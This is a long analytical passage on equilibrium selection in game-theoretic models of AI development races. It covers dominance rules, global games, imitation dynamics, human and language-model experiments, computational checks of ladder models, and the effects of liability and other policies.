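Payoff dominance selects an equilibrium if every player prefers it to all the others. Both firms prefer mutual safety to mutual corner-cutting whenever p is above 0.132, so this rule selects mutual safety wherever that is an equilibrium. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, it selects pacing over racing. Modellers often adopt the rule with little argument. Polborn's result that extra competitors reduce recklessness depends on the rule, and so do the main results of Choi and colleagues.

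A firm that plays Safe does very badly if its rival doesn't. This risk can give firms a reason to settle for the worse outcome even if they can both see the better one, contrary to the usual defence. At p = 0.6, a firm's payoffs are as follows.

| p = 0.6 | Rival Safe | Rival Unsafe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 59 | 5.4 | 32.2 |
| **Unsafe** | 48.6 | 27.2 | 37.9 |

A firm that thinks its rival is equally likely to be Safe or Unsafe does better by being Unsafe, so risk dominance selects mutual Unsafe play. The average payoffs from the two actions are equal when 59 + 5.4 = 189.6(1 − p), which gives p ≈ 0.66. Both rules select mutual safety when p is above 0.66, but they disagree when p is between 0.515 and 0.66.

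Communication between the firms may not settle which equilibrium is played. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) cites Robert Aumann's argument that promises are worth little in a stag hunt, because each player wants the other to cooperate whatever it plans to do itself. At p = 0.6, a firm that intends to be Unsafe earns 48.6 if its rival is Safe and 27.2 if it isn't, so it has as much reason to promise safety as a firm that intends to be Safe.

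Risk dominance has a weakness too. It doesn't explain why a firm should give even odds to its rival's two actions when it knows the rival's payoffs and could try to predict the rival's choice from them. One answer is that firms never know the payoffs exactly.

### When firms nearly agree about the danger

In a global game, each player observes the true payoffs with its own small error. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that these errors can leave only one equilibrium in a game that would have two if everyone knew the payoffs exactly.

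Suppose that each firm in the Safe/Unsafe race has a private estimate of p that may be wrong by up to 0.01 in either direction, and that all values of p seemed equally likely beforehand. A firm whose estimate is below 0.515 plays Unsafe whatever it expects of its rival. A firm whose estimate is 0.52 plays Safe only if it is at least 98 percent sure that its rival will too. But there is a 28 percent chance that the rival's estimate is below 0.515, which would make the rival play Unsafe, so the firm at 0.52 plays Unsafe as well. Its rival can work this out, so Safe is also too risky at slightly higher estimates, and the same reasoning then repeats at estimates above those.

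The reasoning stops at 0.66. A firm at the edge of the Unsafe range thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be above or below its own, and at 0.66 those even odds are enough to justify playing Safe. A similar argument works downwards from 0.921, above which Safe is best whatever the rival does, and stops at the same point. Smaller errors in the estimates add steps to both arguments but don't change where they stop. So at p = 0.6, both firms will play Unsafe if they know the danger almost exactly, even though either equilibrium is possible when they know it exactly.

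The argument has two requirements that an AI race might not meet. First, there must be no public estimate that all firms trust and that is much more precise than their own. If there is one, a firm can infer little about its rival from its private estimate, and both equilibria can return. Second, the firms must think it possible that p lies outside the range with two equilibria. If everyone is certain that p is between 0.55 and 0.9, neither chain can start.

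### When firms doubt each other's motives

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, two countries decide whether to acquire new weapons, and each is unsure how eager the other is to arm. Unlike in a global game, a country can't infer anything about the other's eagerness from its own. Nearly all types of country prefer mutual restraint, but a few would arm whatever the other did. Baliga and Sjöström show that even a tiny chance of meeting such a country can make an arms race the only equilibrium.

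The same can happen in the Safe/Unsafe race. At p = 0.6, suppose that each firm also gets a private benefit from being Unsafe, such as prestige, which is equally likely to be anything from −11 to 11. Without that benefit, a firm would lose 10.36 by leaving mutual safety, so only the 2.9 percent of firms with a benefit larger than 10.36 would be Unsafe against a rival that was sure to be Safe. But a 2.9 percent chance of meeting such a firm makes Unsafe the better choice for firms with slightly smaller benefits, which raises the share to 7.2 percent. Repeating this reasoning raises it to 13.4, 22.5 and 35.7 percent, and it reaches 100 percent at the eighth step.

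This result depends on how widely the benefits vary. At p = 0.75, a firm prefers to be Unsafe against a Safe rival only if its benefit reaches 28.6. If benefits range only from −10 to 10, no firm starts the chain, and both equilibria remain. If they range from −29 to 29, the chain starts but stops when 2.2 percent of firms are Unsafe, and that is the only equilibrium. In both examples, doubts about motives lead to the outcome that risk dominance selects, although a different distribution of benefits could lead to a different one.

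Baliga and Sjöström also give a partial answer to Aumann. If the most aggressive types are rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which countries talk first and an arms race almost never happens. In their explanation, a very tough country always arms, a normal one arms only if it is almost sure that the other will, and a fairly tough one wants to match whatever the other does. The very tough and normal types both send a friendly message to make the other side less likely to arm. The fairly tough type cares most about avoiding a mismatch, so it sends a hostile message, which makes the other side more likely to arm but removes the doubt about what the other side will do. The messages carry information because the fairly tough type sends a different one from the other two.

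Talk doesn't guarantee this outcome, because there is always another equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages. The historical record that Baliga and Sjöström review is also mixed. In 1913, Germany rejected Winston Churchill's proposal to pause naval building, and in 1935 Hitler signed a naval agreement that he did not intend to keep. But the United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere when they signed the test ban treaty of 1963.

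### Copying what works

In evolutionary models, developers don't reason about their rivals. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of 100 developers who race in pairs. Sometimes a developer compares its payoff with another's and is more likely to copy the other's strategy if that strategy earned more. Very rarely, a developer tries a different strategy at random. In the long run, the population spends most of its time at the strategy that is easiest to reach and hardest to leave. With two strategies and a large population, this is the risk-dominant strategy.

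In Han and colleagues' race, an Unsafe developer advances s times as fast as a Safe one. If the final prize is close, it outweighs all other income, and two Safe developers do better than two Unsafe ones when p is above 1 − 1/s. But evolution favours safety only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues conclude that when p is between the two, developers need outside incentives to be safe.

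Under their payoffs, this range contains two different problems. From p = 0.33 to 0.67, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and no selection rule could lead to mutual safety, because mutual safety becomes an equilibrium only when p reaches 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67. Evolution selects the worse of two equilibria only from 0.67 to 0.78. The simulated population spends 81 percent of its time at the always-Unsafe strategy when p = 0.75, and almost none when p = 0.9.

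If the prize is very distant, developers who copy their rival's last move can make safety much easier to sustain. With s = 1.5 and no outside monitoring, evolution favours always being Safe over always being Unsafe only when p is above 0.64. For a developer that starts Safe and then copies its rival, the threshold is 0.25. Part of this drop comes from assuming that a copier bears none of the risk of disaster when it turns Unsafe in response to an Unsafe rival. If it bore the same risk as its rival, the threshold would be 0.5.

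Stafford and Trager object that *To regulate or not*, another paper by Han's group that uses this approach, "does not model the actors' strategic choices" and assumes that natural selection can eliminate unsafe developers. In Stafford and Trager's model, a failure also harms the other players. The objection is strong where a disaster would be shared and final, since imitation requires survivors who can look back on many earlier races, which a few AI companies in a single race can't do. But selection doesn't always eliminate unsafe developers, and at p = 0.75 it favours them. Companies also imitate each other's release schedules and safety practices without working out an equilibrium, so imitation may describe some of their behaviour better than perfect foresight does.

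### Reasoning towards an equilibrium

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to model how rational players would arrive at an equilibrium. In their tracing procedure, which sGameSolver adapts, each player starts with a prior belief about what the others will do and gradually replaces it with what they are actually choosing. For almost every game, a given set of priors leads to a single equilibrium.

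In the Safe/Unsafe race, the outcome depends on the prior. At p = 0.6, firms end at mutual safety if their prior probability that a rival plays Safe is above 68 percent, and at mutual corner-cutting if it is lower. With a prior of 50 percent, the procedure switches to mutual safety at p = 0.66, the same threshold as risk dominance. Anyone who uses the procedure to predict an AI race therefore has to explain where the firms' priors come from.

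In larger games, the equilibrium that the procedure selects can also be hard to compute. *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani, 2018) proves that finding it is PSPACE-complete, even with only two players. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes, and a PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Finding any equilibrium can be hard, but once found, it is easy to verify as an equilibrium. There is no obvious quick way to check that it is the one the procedure selects.

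Goldberg and colleagues also construct games in which the path changes direction exponentially many times. Players would have to switch between relying less and more on their priors too many times for anyone to manage.

The proof shows that, in the hardest cases, the tracing procedure requires a calculation that no known computer could complete. Real companies couldn't complete it either, which counts against the procedure as a description of how they reach an equilibrium. The Safe/Unsafe race takes only a line of algebra, so the proof gives no reason to reject the procedure there. It matters more for races in which firms have many possible strategies, where a modeller can't simply assume that the firms would complete the calculation.

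### Habit, learning and software

Firms might instead adjust step by step, each responding to its rival's last move. This kind of learning can lead to either pure equilibrium, depending on where the firms start.

If the danger changes slowly, the firms' starting point can matter for a long time. Suppose p rises from a low level as AI becomes more capable. Firms that begin Unsafe have no reason to change until p passes 0.921, even though both would have been better off Safe once p passed 0.132. If p falls from a high level instead, firms that begin Safe stay Safe until p drops below 0.515.

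| Selection rule | Mutual safety if p is above |
|---|---|
| Payoff dominance | 0.515 |
| Risk dominance | 0.66 |
| Small private errors about p | 0.66 |
| Imitation in a large population, with rare experiments | 0.66 |
| Tracing from an even prior | 0.66 |
| Step-by-step adjustment from a Safe start | 0.515 |
| Step-by-step adjustment from an Unsafe start | 0.921 |

The agreement at 0.66 is less impressive than it looks, because each of those four rules uses even odds at some step. A firm that has watched its rival for years will have better information than that.

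A computer program can also select an equilibrium without anyone intending it. In the Safe/Unsafe race, a program that repeatedly calculates best responses will report mutual corner-cutting at every p up to 0.921 if it starts from a zero probability that the rival is Safe. If it starts from a probability of one half, it reports mutual corner-cutting only up to 0.66. In larger models, some equilibria can't be reached from any starting point, as Kryukov proved for the Pakes-McGuire algorithm in the model of learning and forgetting.

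### People in the race

In two experiments from 2026, participants played the repeated version of the race. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company in one race against one other person. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw each other's choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The prize was £2, on top of a fixed payment of £2.

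The treatments differed only in the maximum risk, which is the risk for a player who chose Unsafe in every round and won or tied. It was 10, 60 or 90 percent. The table shows how often people chose Unsafe from the second round on, alongside several predictions. The payoff-dominance and risk-dominance columns are for the simple game in which each firm is always Safe or always Unsafe. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) reports the evolutionary predictions, which come from Fernández Domingos and Han's model with two copying strategies added.

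| Maximum risk | Payoff dominance | Risk dominance | Evolutionary model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 0% | 100% | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 1.9% | 56.4% |

None of the predictions is close to how people behaved. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the hypothesis that people would act more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but found practically no difference. They added the 10 percent treatment later. People acted somewhat less safely in it, but the groups also differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69 percent of the group at 10 percent and 23 percent of the group at 60 percent. The difference in behaviour is not significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

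The evolutionary model fits the results better if imitation is very noisy. In the best fit, a developer has only a 52.5 percent chance of copying another that earned 10 more. A model this random produces rates fairly close to one half under most conditions, so the fit is weak evidence that people select equilibria by imitation.

The averages also can't show whether each pair settled on an equilibrium. A rate of 56 percent could come from some pairs being Safe throughout and others Unsafe throughout, or from everyone switching back and forth. Winners were Unsafe more often than losers, but the two rates tended to rise and fall together from race to race, especially at higher risk. Pairs reaching different equilibria could produce this pattern, but so could players reacting to each other. Each person played only one race, so nobody could learn from earlier partners what to expect. A direct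 test of the two dominance rules would need players to commit to Safe or Unsafe for a whole race, over many races with new partners, at values of p on both sides of 0.66.

The clearest pattern was that players responded to their rival, with the odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubling if the rival had just chosen it. The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. But this estimate is statistically significant only if the regression includes the player's first choice, and its sign reverses after rounds in which the player chose Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these analyses as exploratory and warn against reading them as causal.

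We would learn little about equilibrium selection even from a firm result about falling behind, because a laggard that takes more risks may be following its strategy in a single equilibrium. In the deployment model of Stafford and colleagues, a laggard cuts corners if it is hostile enough to the leader and close enough to have a chance of winning, but waits if it is too far behind. We therefore can't conclude from seeing a laggard cut corners that the players failed to reach a safer equilibrium that was available.

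### Language models in the race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same race, each against itself, and collected 60 sequences of play from each. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent (GPT-5-nano) to 83 percent (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), compared with 56 percent for people. Five of the models responded to the maximum risk as follows.

| Share of Unsafe choices | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
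|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was almost the same as people's, but it played differently. People's next choice depended mostly on their rival's last choice, which did little to predict what GPT-5.4-nano would do. People also varied much more from one another. When Pham and colleagues sorted all the sequences into eleven common patterns, people produced all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three.

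Claude Opus 5 came closest to following one of the selection rules. It chose Unsafe in nearly every decision at 10 percent risk and in almost none at 90 percent. Its overall Unsafe rate of 33 percent suggests that it also nearly always chose Safe at 60 percent, as payoff dominance predicts. But two copies of one model given equivalent descriptions of the race will often make the same choice, so both can choose Safe without either having predicted the other's choice. Races between different models would be a better test.

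The wording of the task may also affect which equilibrium players choose. Both experiments called the actions "Safe" and "Unsafe", and these labels could make one outcome more obvious than the other. Pham and colleagues replaced the labels with the letters P and Q in tests of a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Changing the story around the race then altered the model's choices when P meant Safe, but not when Q did. In a comprehension test, the small model often failed to keep track of the race, so its choices may reflect confusion more than strategy. Pham and colleagues did not report the same test for the seven main models.

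People's attitude to risk, measured by a choice among gambles before the race, hardly predicted their play, but instructions about risk had a much larger effect on AI models. When Pham and colleagues told models what attitude to risk to adopt, moving from the most cautious to the boldest description raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. If companies delegate such decisions to AI agents, the instructions they write could matter more than the equilibrium that a theory of rational play selects.

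Falling behind had no consistent effect on how often the models played Unsafe. In races with three to five players and no instructions about risk, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about 85 percent of the time in any position. When told to take risks, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe more often when leading than when last, possibly because playing Unsafe had put it in the lead.

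## What would a full check of an AI race model involve?

The races in those experiments have so few strategies that a modeller can list their equilibria by hand. A race in which labs advance through levels of capability over many periods needs a computer search, and nobody appears to have published such a search for an AI race as of December 2026.

The economics database IDEAS lists only two works that cite the 2009 version of *A Dynamic Quality Ladder Model with Entry and Exit*, and one of them is about AI. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) study private regulators who compete to inspect AI companies. They cite the ladder paper once, for the point that barriers to entry may limit the number of AI companies, and use none of its methods. In their model, companies see how good their regulator is and then choose to be safe or unsafe. At intermediate levels of risk, all companies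 being safe and all being unsafe can both be equilibria, and Bova and colleagues assume that imitation leads to the risk-dominant one. At a few parameter values, one company being safe and the other unsafe is also an equilibrium, but they exclude it because imitation never leads to it.

*The Power Game* (2026), a draft paper about two labs that compete for computing power, comes closer in method. The state in its model is the capability gap between the labs. The paper solves a three-period version by working backwards from the last period, on a grid of 41 gaps and seven training levels, and relies on a rule for choosing among equilibria. It mentions homotopy as one way to solve the longer game but doesn't report using it to trace equilibria. The model also leaves out safety decisions and the risk of disaster.

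### A race small enough to check by hand

A race with a single rung shows what a full check should produce. Two labs are level, and each earns 10 per period and values the next period's profit at 0.9 times the current period's. In each period, each lab can pay 2.5 for safety. A lab that doesn't pay has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster in that period, which would permanently end both labs' profits.

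If both labs always pay, each is worth 75. A lab that skipped one payment would save 2.5 and lose 0.9 × 0.05 × 75 = 3.4, so both keep paying. If neither ever pays, each is worth 53.3. A lab that paid once would gain 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 53.3 = 2.3, which is less than the 2.5 it would spend, so neither starts paying. A lab's future is worth more when its rival also pays, so the lab has more reason to protect it.

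| Equilibrium | Value to each lab | Chance of disaster within ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| Both always pay | 75 | 0% |
| Each pays 32 percent of the time | 57.5 | 50% |
| Neither pays | 53.3 | 64% |

Labs that maximised their joint value would both pay. We can therefore test the claim that rivalry makes labs cut corners by subtracting the chance of disaster under the joint plan from the chance in equilibrium. Here the difference is 0, 50 or 64 percentage points, depending on the equilibrium. Reporting only the 64-point difference would give the result for just one equilibrium.

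### Adding safety to the ladder

The two labs are now on the 18-rung ladder. In each period a lab spends x on speed and s on safety. Speed works as before. A lab on rung ω adds ηk(ω)/(1 + γs) to the period's total hazard H, where η sets the overall level of danger, k(ω) rises with capability, and γ measures how effective safety spending is. Both labs get through the period with probability e^(−H). Otherwise the game ends and both get nothing from then on.

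The value of a lab's position is then

V = max over x, s ≥ 0 of { π − x − s + βe^(−H)[ αx/(1 + αx) · W1 + 1/(1 + αx) · W0 ] }.

This is the earlier Bellman equation with two additions, the cost of safety and the chance of survival. The risk of disaster gives a lab less reason to spend on speed, because it may not survive to benefit from success. With α = 3, β = 0.925 and a gain from success of 4, a 10 percent chance of disaster lowers spending on speed from 0.78 to 0.72. A lab choosing how much to spend on safety ignores what its rival would lose in a disaster, whereas the joint plan counts both labs' losses.

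The modeller also has to decide where the danger comes from. Gan distinguishes state hazard, the danger of having a capable system in use, from step hazard, the danger of training a stronger one. The formula above contains only state hazard. Adding step hazard would make spending on speed dangerous in itself and might change which equilibria exist.

Computing the test number for each equilibrium takes ten passes through the states. Let Q(t) be the probability of surviving t more periods from a given state. Q(0) is 1, and each later Q(t) is e^(−H) times the average of Q(t − 1) over the states the labs may reach next. If both labs start on the bottom rung, the chance of disaster within ten periods is 1 − Q(10) for that state. The modeller should fix the claim before tracing begins, for example that in every equilibrium found, this chance is at least ten percentage points higher than under the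 joint plan.

### Where to start and what to trace

The easiest starting point is again a race in which spending has no effect. In that case α and γ are both zero, and the value of each state follows from a set of linear equations. The modeller can then raise α to its intended value, then do the same for γ.

Another starting point is a race without danger (η = 0), where labs have no reason to spend on safety and so play the ordinary ladder. That ladder can have several equilibria when firms rarely slip, so the modeller should trace a path from each one. *Equilibrium Multiplicity* (2024), a study of cities with an application to Chicago, likewise starts from a city simple enough to solve by hand and follows a path from each of its equilibria. If paths from different starting points reach different equilibria at the same final parameters, the race has more than one equilibrium at those parameters.

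The level of danger, η, is the natural parameter to trace first, because the claim is about disasters. The slip rate, δ, and the effectiveness of safety spending, γ, can then each be traced at several levels of danger. Where traces along different parameters meet at the same parameter values, they should include the same equilibria. If an equilibrium appears in only one of them, the other is missing a branch.

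The modeller should add exit next and entry last, because adding both at once would hide which of them created a new equilibrium. The modeller can begin with scrap values so low that no lab ever leaves, then raise them gradually. With exit but no entry, a lab that drives out its rival has the market to itself for good. Lowering the cost of entry from a prohibitive level then shows whether newcomers make driving out a rival pointless. The random scrap values and setup costs also need a smooth distribution. The uniform distribution creates kinks in the path, and Kryukov and his co-authors recommend a bell-shaped beta distribution if the kinks cause trouble.

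### How long the computer would take

In the user's guide by Kryukov and his co-authors, tracing a ladder with nine rungs (162 equations) took 15 seconds. Tracing one with 18 rungs (648 equations) took 24 minutes, and one with 27 (1,458 equations) took just over five hours. The time grows roughly with the cube of the number of equations, because a larger model needs more steps and each step takes longer. These timings probably come from a 1 GHz Athlon computer, which the guide names for its other timings. The cubic rule gives the following times for a single trace on that machine.

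| Version of the race | Equations | Time for one trace |
|---|---|---|
| 18 rungs, no safety choice | 648 | 24 minutes (measured) |
| With a safety choice | 972 | 1.4 hours |
| With a safety choice, entry and exit | 1,406 | 4 hours |
| With one five-step safety level that both labs share | 4,860 | 1 week |
| With a five-step safety level for each lab | 24,300 | 2.5 years |

Including a safety choice adds a third unknown in each of the 324 states, bringing the number of equations to 972. Allowing entry and exit adds a position outside the market and the probabilities of entering and leaving.

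The last two rows treat safety as something labs accumulate, which is more realistic if today's research also protects later systems. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the baseline rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. If each lab has its own safety level with five steps, each lab can be in 90 positions, so the two labs have 8,100 states with three unknowns in each. The trace would take about 1.7 million steps of 44 seconds each, or about 2.5 years. This estimate may be too low, since the measured times grew slightly faster than the cube of the number of unknowns. If both labs draw on the same safety research, the model needs only one shared safety level, and the estimate falls to a week.

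Newer hardware and software would shorten these times greatly. In sGameSolver's documentation, the package solves a random game with 64 states, two players and four actions in 15 seconds. That game has 640 unknowns, about as many as the 18-rung ladder, which took a hundred times as long. A hundredfold gain would cut 2.5 years to nine days. The comparison is rough because the package solved for one equilibrium of a random game, rather than tracing an economic parameter through states where firms start and stop investing.

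Computers can also run many traces at once, although the steps within each trace must run in order. Blevins and Jeong solved their eight equations more than 500 billion times in 38 hours on one machine with 48 processor cores. A similar machine could run 48 traces of the 972-equation race at once, for example one for each of 48 slip rates. Even at the old speed, they would all finish in about an hour and a half.

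How a modeller formulates the race also affects the computing time and memory a check needs. Each equation involves only a few nearby states, so almost every entry in the matrix of derivatives is zero. Storing only the nonzero entries cut the time for one trace of the learning model from 29 hours to under two. For 24,300 equations, the full matrix would take up 4.7 gigabytes, more than the old computer's memory.

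Continuous time would help as well. In a single period of the largest race, five events can each happen or not: either of the two labs can succeed at speed, either can succeed at safety, and the outside alternative can improve. That makes 32 combinations. In continuous time, only one of the five events can happen at any moment. But this would also remove any equilibria that depend on simultaneous moves, so the modeller would be checking a slightly different race.

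Kinks also account for much of the computing time. The learning model has 1,800 equations, more than the 27-rung ladder, yet its trace took only a third as long, probably because its path has no kinks. A modeller could avoid most kinks by making the first unit of spending always worthwhile. The trace would then run faster, but the model could no longer show a laggard giving up completely, which may be one of the outcomes worth finding.

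### How the answer could still be wrong

A coarse grid of training amounts can create equilibria that the real game lacks. In *The Power Game*, two evenly matched labs can't both stay idle in a one-period race, because the benefit of a little training rises in proportion to the amount while the cost rises with its square. Suppose training by an amount ε brings in ε and costs ε²/2. Any amount between 0 and 2 is then profitable. If the smallest amount above zero on the modeller's grid is 3, staying idle will appear to be an equilibrium.

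Widely spaced rungs can also remove an equilibrium. In the example from Fudenberg and Koh with a constant hazard of 0.9, tied firms return to pacing only if they are within about 0.06 of the safety threshold. On a ladder with rungs 0.1 apart, two firms that rose one rung too far would race from then on. The modeller should therefore repeat the check on a finer ladder. With 27 rungs and a safety choice, one trace would take about 16 hours on the old computer.

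A trace can also miss a whole branch, even in the single-rung race. Let h be the chance that a lab causes a disaster in a period when it doesn't pay for safety. A path that starts at h = 0 follows the equilibrium in which neither lab pays until h reaches 0.061. It then turns back along the mixed equilibrium to 0.037, and from there follows the equilibrium in which both pay to h = 1. At h = 0.7, neither lab paying is also an equilibrium, because a lab whose rival doesn't pay has at most a 30 percent chance of surviving each period, so paying 2.5 for safety gains it only 2.1. The path misses this equilibrium, and on its own would suggest that extreme danger makes labs careful. A second trace, started at h = 1 with neither lab paying, would find the missing equilibrium on a separate path that turns at h = 0.61 and goes back to h = 1.

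All the times in the table assume symmetric strategies. Under these, a leader can behave differently from a laggard, but one lab can't be careful in a position where the other would be reckless. Dropping the assumption doubles the number of equations, so the race with a safety choice would take 11 hours instead of 1.4. The extra time could be worthwhile. Blevins and Jeong found several equilibria in some cases, most of them asymmetric. In the median such case, the share of time that both firms spend in the market differed by 13 percentage points across the equilibria.

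Some points on a path may not be equilibria, as in the price-setting game of Judd and colleagues. Gan gives an example in which the period of rapid progress lasts nine months. If each lab puts half of its computing power into capability research, the equilibrium condition holds, but each lab gets a lower payoff than it would from any nearby choice. Each lab would do better by slowing almost to zero or by racing at the maximum. The modeller therefore has to compare each lab's spending with every alternative, in every state.

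The modeller also needs evidence from outside the model about how dangerous AI development is. Gan takes the baseline 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent for AI catastrophe. When Gan recalibrates the model to a 25 percent chance, the gap between racing and a common pace shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The split between state and step hazard also affects which outcomes are equilibria. If state hazard makes up more than about 79 percent of the total, labs that each put half of their computing power into capability research are no longer in equilibrium, however strongly the prize rewards speed. A trace along η can show at which levels of danger every equilibrium found supports the claim, but not which of those levels is realistic.

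## What happens to policy advice when a model has several equilibria?

To test a policy, a modeller solves the model, changes a rule, solves it again and attributes the difference to the change. If the changed model has several equilibria, this experiment shows only that firms would play one of them. Kryukov and his co-authors make this point in their user's guide to homotopy tracing, and add that a modeller who knows more of the equilibria can at least bound the policy's possible effects. The modeller's advice would then give a range of possible outcomes.

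### A liability law in the Safe/Unsafe race

Suppose p is 0.45, so both firms are Unsafe and each expects 37.4. A new liability law lets smaller accidents bankrupt a firm, which raises p to 0.75. Accidents are no more common, but an Unsafe firm is more likely to lose everything. If the firms move to mutual safety, each gets 59, a gain of 21.6. If they stay Unsafe, each gets 17, a loss of 20.4, and the public faces the same accidents. The firms should welcome the law only if the chance of a move to safety is above 49 percent, and the payoffs alone don't determine that chance.

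| The law raises p to | Stable equilibria | Each firm's payoff if both stay Unsafe | Each firm's payoff if both become Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Unsafe | 34 | not an equilibrium |
| 0.60 | Unsafe, Safe | 27.2 | 59 |
| 0.75 | Unsafe, Safe | 17 | 59 |
| 0.93 | Safe | not an equilibrium | 59 |

Modellers who compute a single equilibrium can reach opposite conclusions about the two middle rows. A modeller who calculates best responses from the firms' present behaviour will find no change until p passes 0.921 and conclude that moderate liability only makes firms poorer. Another who assumes payoff dominance will find mutual safety as soon as p passes 0.515 and conclude that a small increase is enough.

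If firms adjust step by step, a strict temporary law could achieve more than a moderate permanent one. At p = 0.93, neither firm has a reason to stay Unsafe. Once both are Safe, the government could relax the law until p fell to 0.60, and they would remain Safe, because a firm that switched to Unsafe alone would get 48.6 instead of 59. A permanent law that set p at 0.75 might leave both firms Unsafe. But at p = 0.60, a firm needs to be 68 percent sure that its rival is Safe to stay Safe itself, so a rumour could send both firms back to Unsafe.

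The lag is much shorter if firms can copy each other's last move, because both outcomes are then equilibria only when p is between about 0.65 and 0.76. A law that raised p to 0.77 would be strict enough, but the government could relax it only a little afterwards.

### Removing a bad equilibrium

The liability law creates a safe equilibrium at p = 0.75 without removing the unsafe one. An expected fine of 12 on unsafe work would remove the unsafe equilibrium, because a firm facing an Unsafe rival gains only 11.6 by being Unsafe too. A promise to pay 12 to any firm that stays Safe and loses to an Unsafe rival would also remove it. A Safe firm would then get 17.4 against an Unsafe rival, more than the 17 it would get by being Unsafe too. Both firms therefore choose Safe, and the government never has to pay, provided it can check which firms were Safe.

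At p = 0.45 such a promise would work badly. The government would have to offer more than 32 to keep a firm Safe against an Unsafe rival, and a firm facing a Safe rival would still gain by being Unsafe. In each pure equilibrium, one firm would be Safe and the other Unsafe, so the government would have to pay.

Governments can also try to move firms from one equilibrium to another without changing any payoffs. At p = 0.75, where a firm needs only a little confidence in its rival, a joint announcement backed by modest inspection might be enough. Many policies instead change how firms behave within their current equilibrium, for example by making them race a little more carefully.

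### Rules against predatory pricing

Antitrust economists have measured how much of a policy's effect comes from removing equilibria. In the 2014 version of *The Economics of Predation*, Besanko and colleagues study two firms whose costs fall as they make sales. Firms can enter and exit, and they don't forget what they have learned. The baseline has three equilibria. In the most aggressive one, each firm offers to pay the first buyer 34.78 to take its product. The winner then charges almost nothing, and the loser has a 22 percent chance of leaving in each period until it makes a sale. If the loser leaves, the survivor charges about 8.60. In the most accommodating equilibrium, prices start at 5.05, both firms stay, and the long-run price is 5.24.

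Besanko and colleagues then imagine a regulator who can force firms to ignore predatory incentives when setting prices. They try three rules because economists disagree about what counts as predatory. The strictest makes firms ignore the future and maximise current profit. A middle rule lets a firm cut prices to gain experience, but not to stop its rival from gaining any. The narrowest forbids only price cuts that are profitable because they make the rival more likely to leave the market.

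To see which equilibria depend on these incentives, they gradually reduce the incentives to zero and trace how each equilibrium changes. An equilibrium survives if its path reaches the regulated game, and is eliminated by the rule if its path turns back to the unregulated game. Where there were several equilibria, the strict and middle rules eliminated at least 96 percent of them, and the narrow rule eliminated between 49 and 69 percent. The eliminated equilibria had higher long-run prices and more concentrated markets on average, while the accommodating equilibria changed little. These percentages count equilibria, so they don't measure how often real firms would have played the eliminated ones.

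A small change in technology can decide whether the narrow rule eliminates any equilibria. All three remain if each doubling of experience cuts costs by 25 percent, but if it cuts them by 20 percent, the rule eliminates the two aggressive equilibria.

The strictest rule always left exactly one equilibrium, so its outcome is the easiest to predict. But it also stopped firms from cutting prices to gain experience, which reduced the discounted benefit to consumers by 43 percent on average across the learning speeds and degrees of product similarity that Besanko and colleagues tried. The middle rule reduced it by only 2 percent and raised consumers' long-run benefit per period by 19 percent. These averages are not forecasts either, because Besanko and colleagues don't model how firms would move between equilibria, and they point out that it is unclear which equilibria to compare when both the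 regulated and the unregulated game have several.

They also suggest influencing firms' expectations directly. Predatory pricing is worthwhile only if firms expect it to work, so an authority might prevent it by publishing guidelines, speaking out against it and bringing a few prominent cases.

Some conclusions survive a change of equilibrium. Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2019), in *How Efficient Is Dynamic Competition?*, compare the equilibria of a similar model with the choices of a planner who maximises the total benefit to firms and consumers. Competition wastes little of that benefit, even though firms behave quite differently from the planner. Their unpublished 2016 draft, *Is Dynamic Competition Socially Beneficial?*, gives figures that may differ from the final ones. In 80 percent of the cases they computed, the loss was below 15 percent of the value the industry adds, and it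 was "not so bad" even in the worst equilibria. One reason is that having too many firms wastes setup costs but gives consumers more variety. A regulator who cared only about total benefit could therefore worry less about which equilibrium firms play. In an AI race, one equilibrium may end in disaster and another may not, and extra variety would not make up for a disaster.

### Consolidation

Merging AI developers looks attractive in models where more rivals mean more danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list consolidation among the policies that can improve welfare in some environments, along with limits on resources, commitment devices and the entry of a cautious public developer. In Gan's calibration, going from three labs to two cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent.

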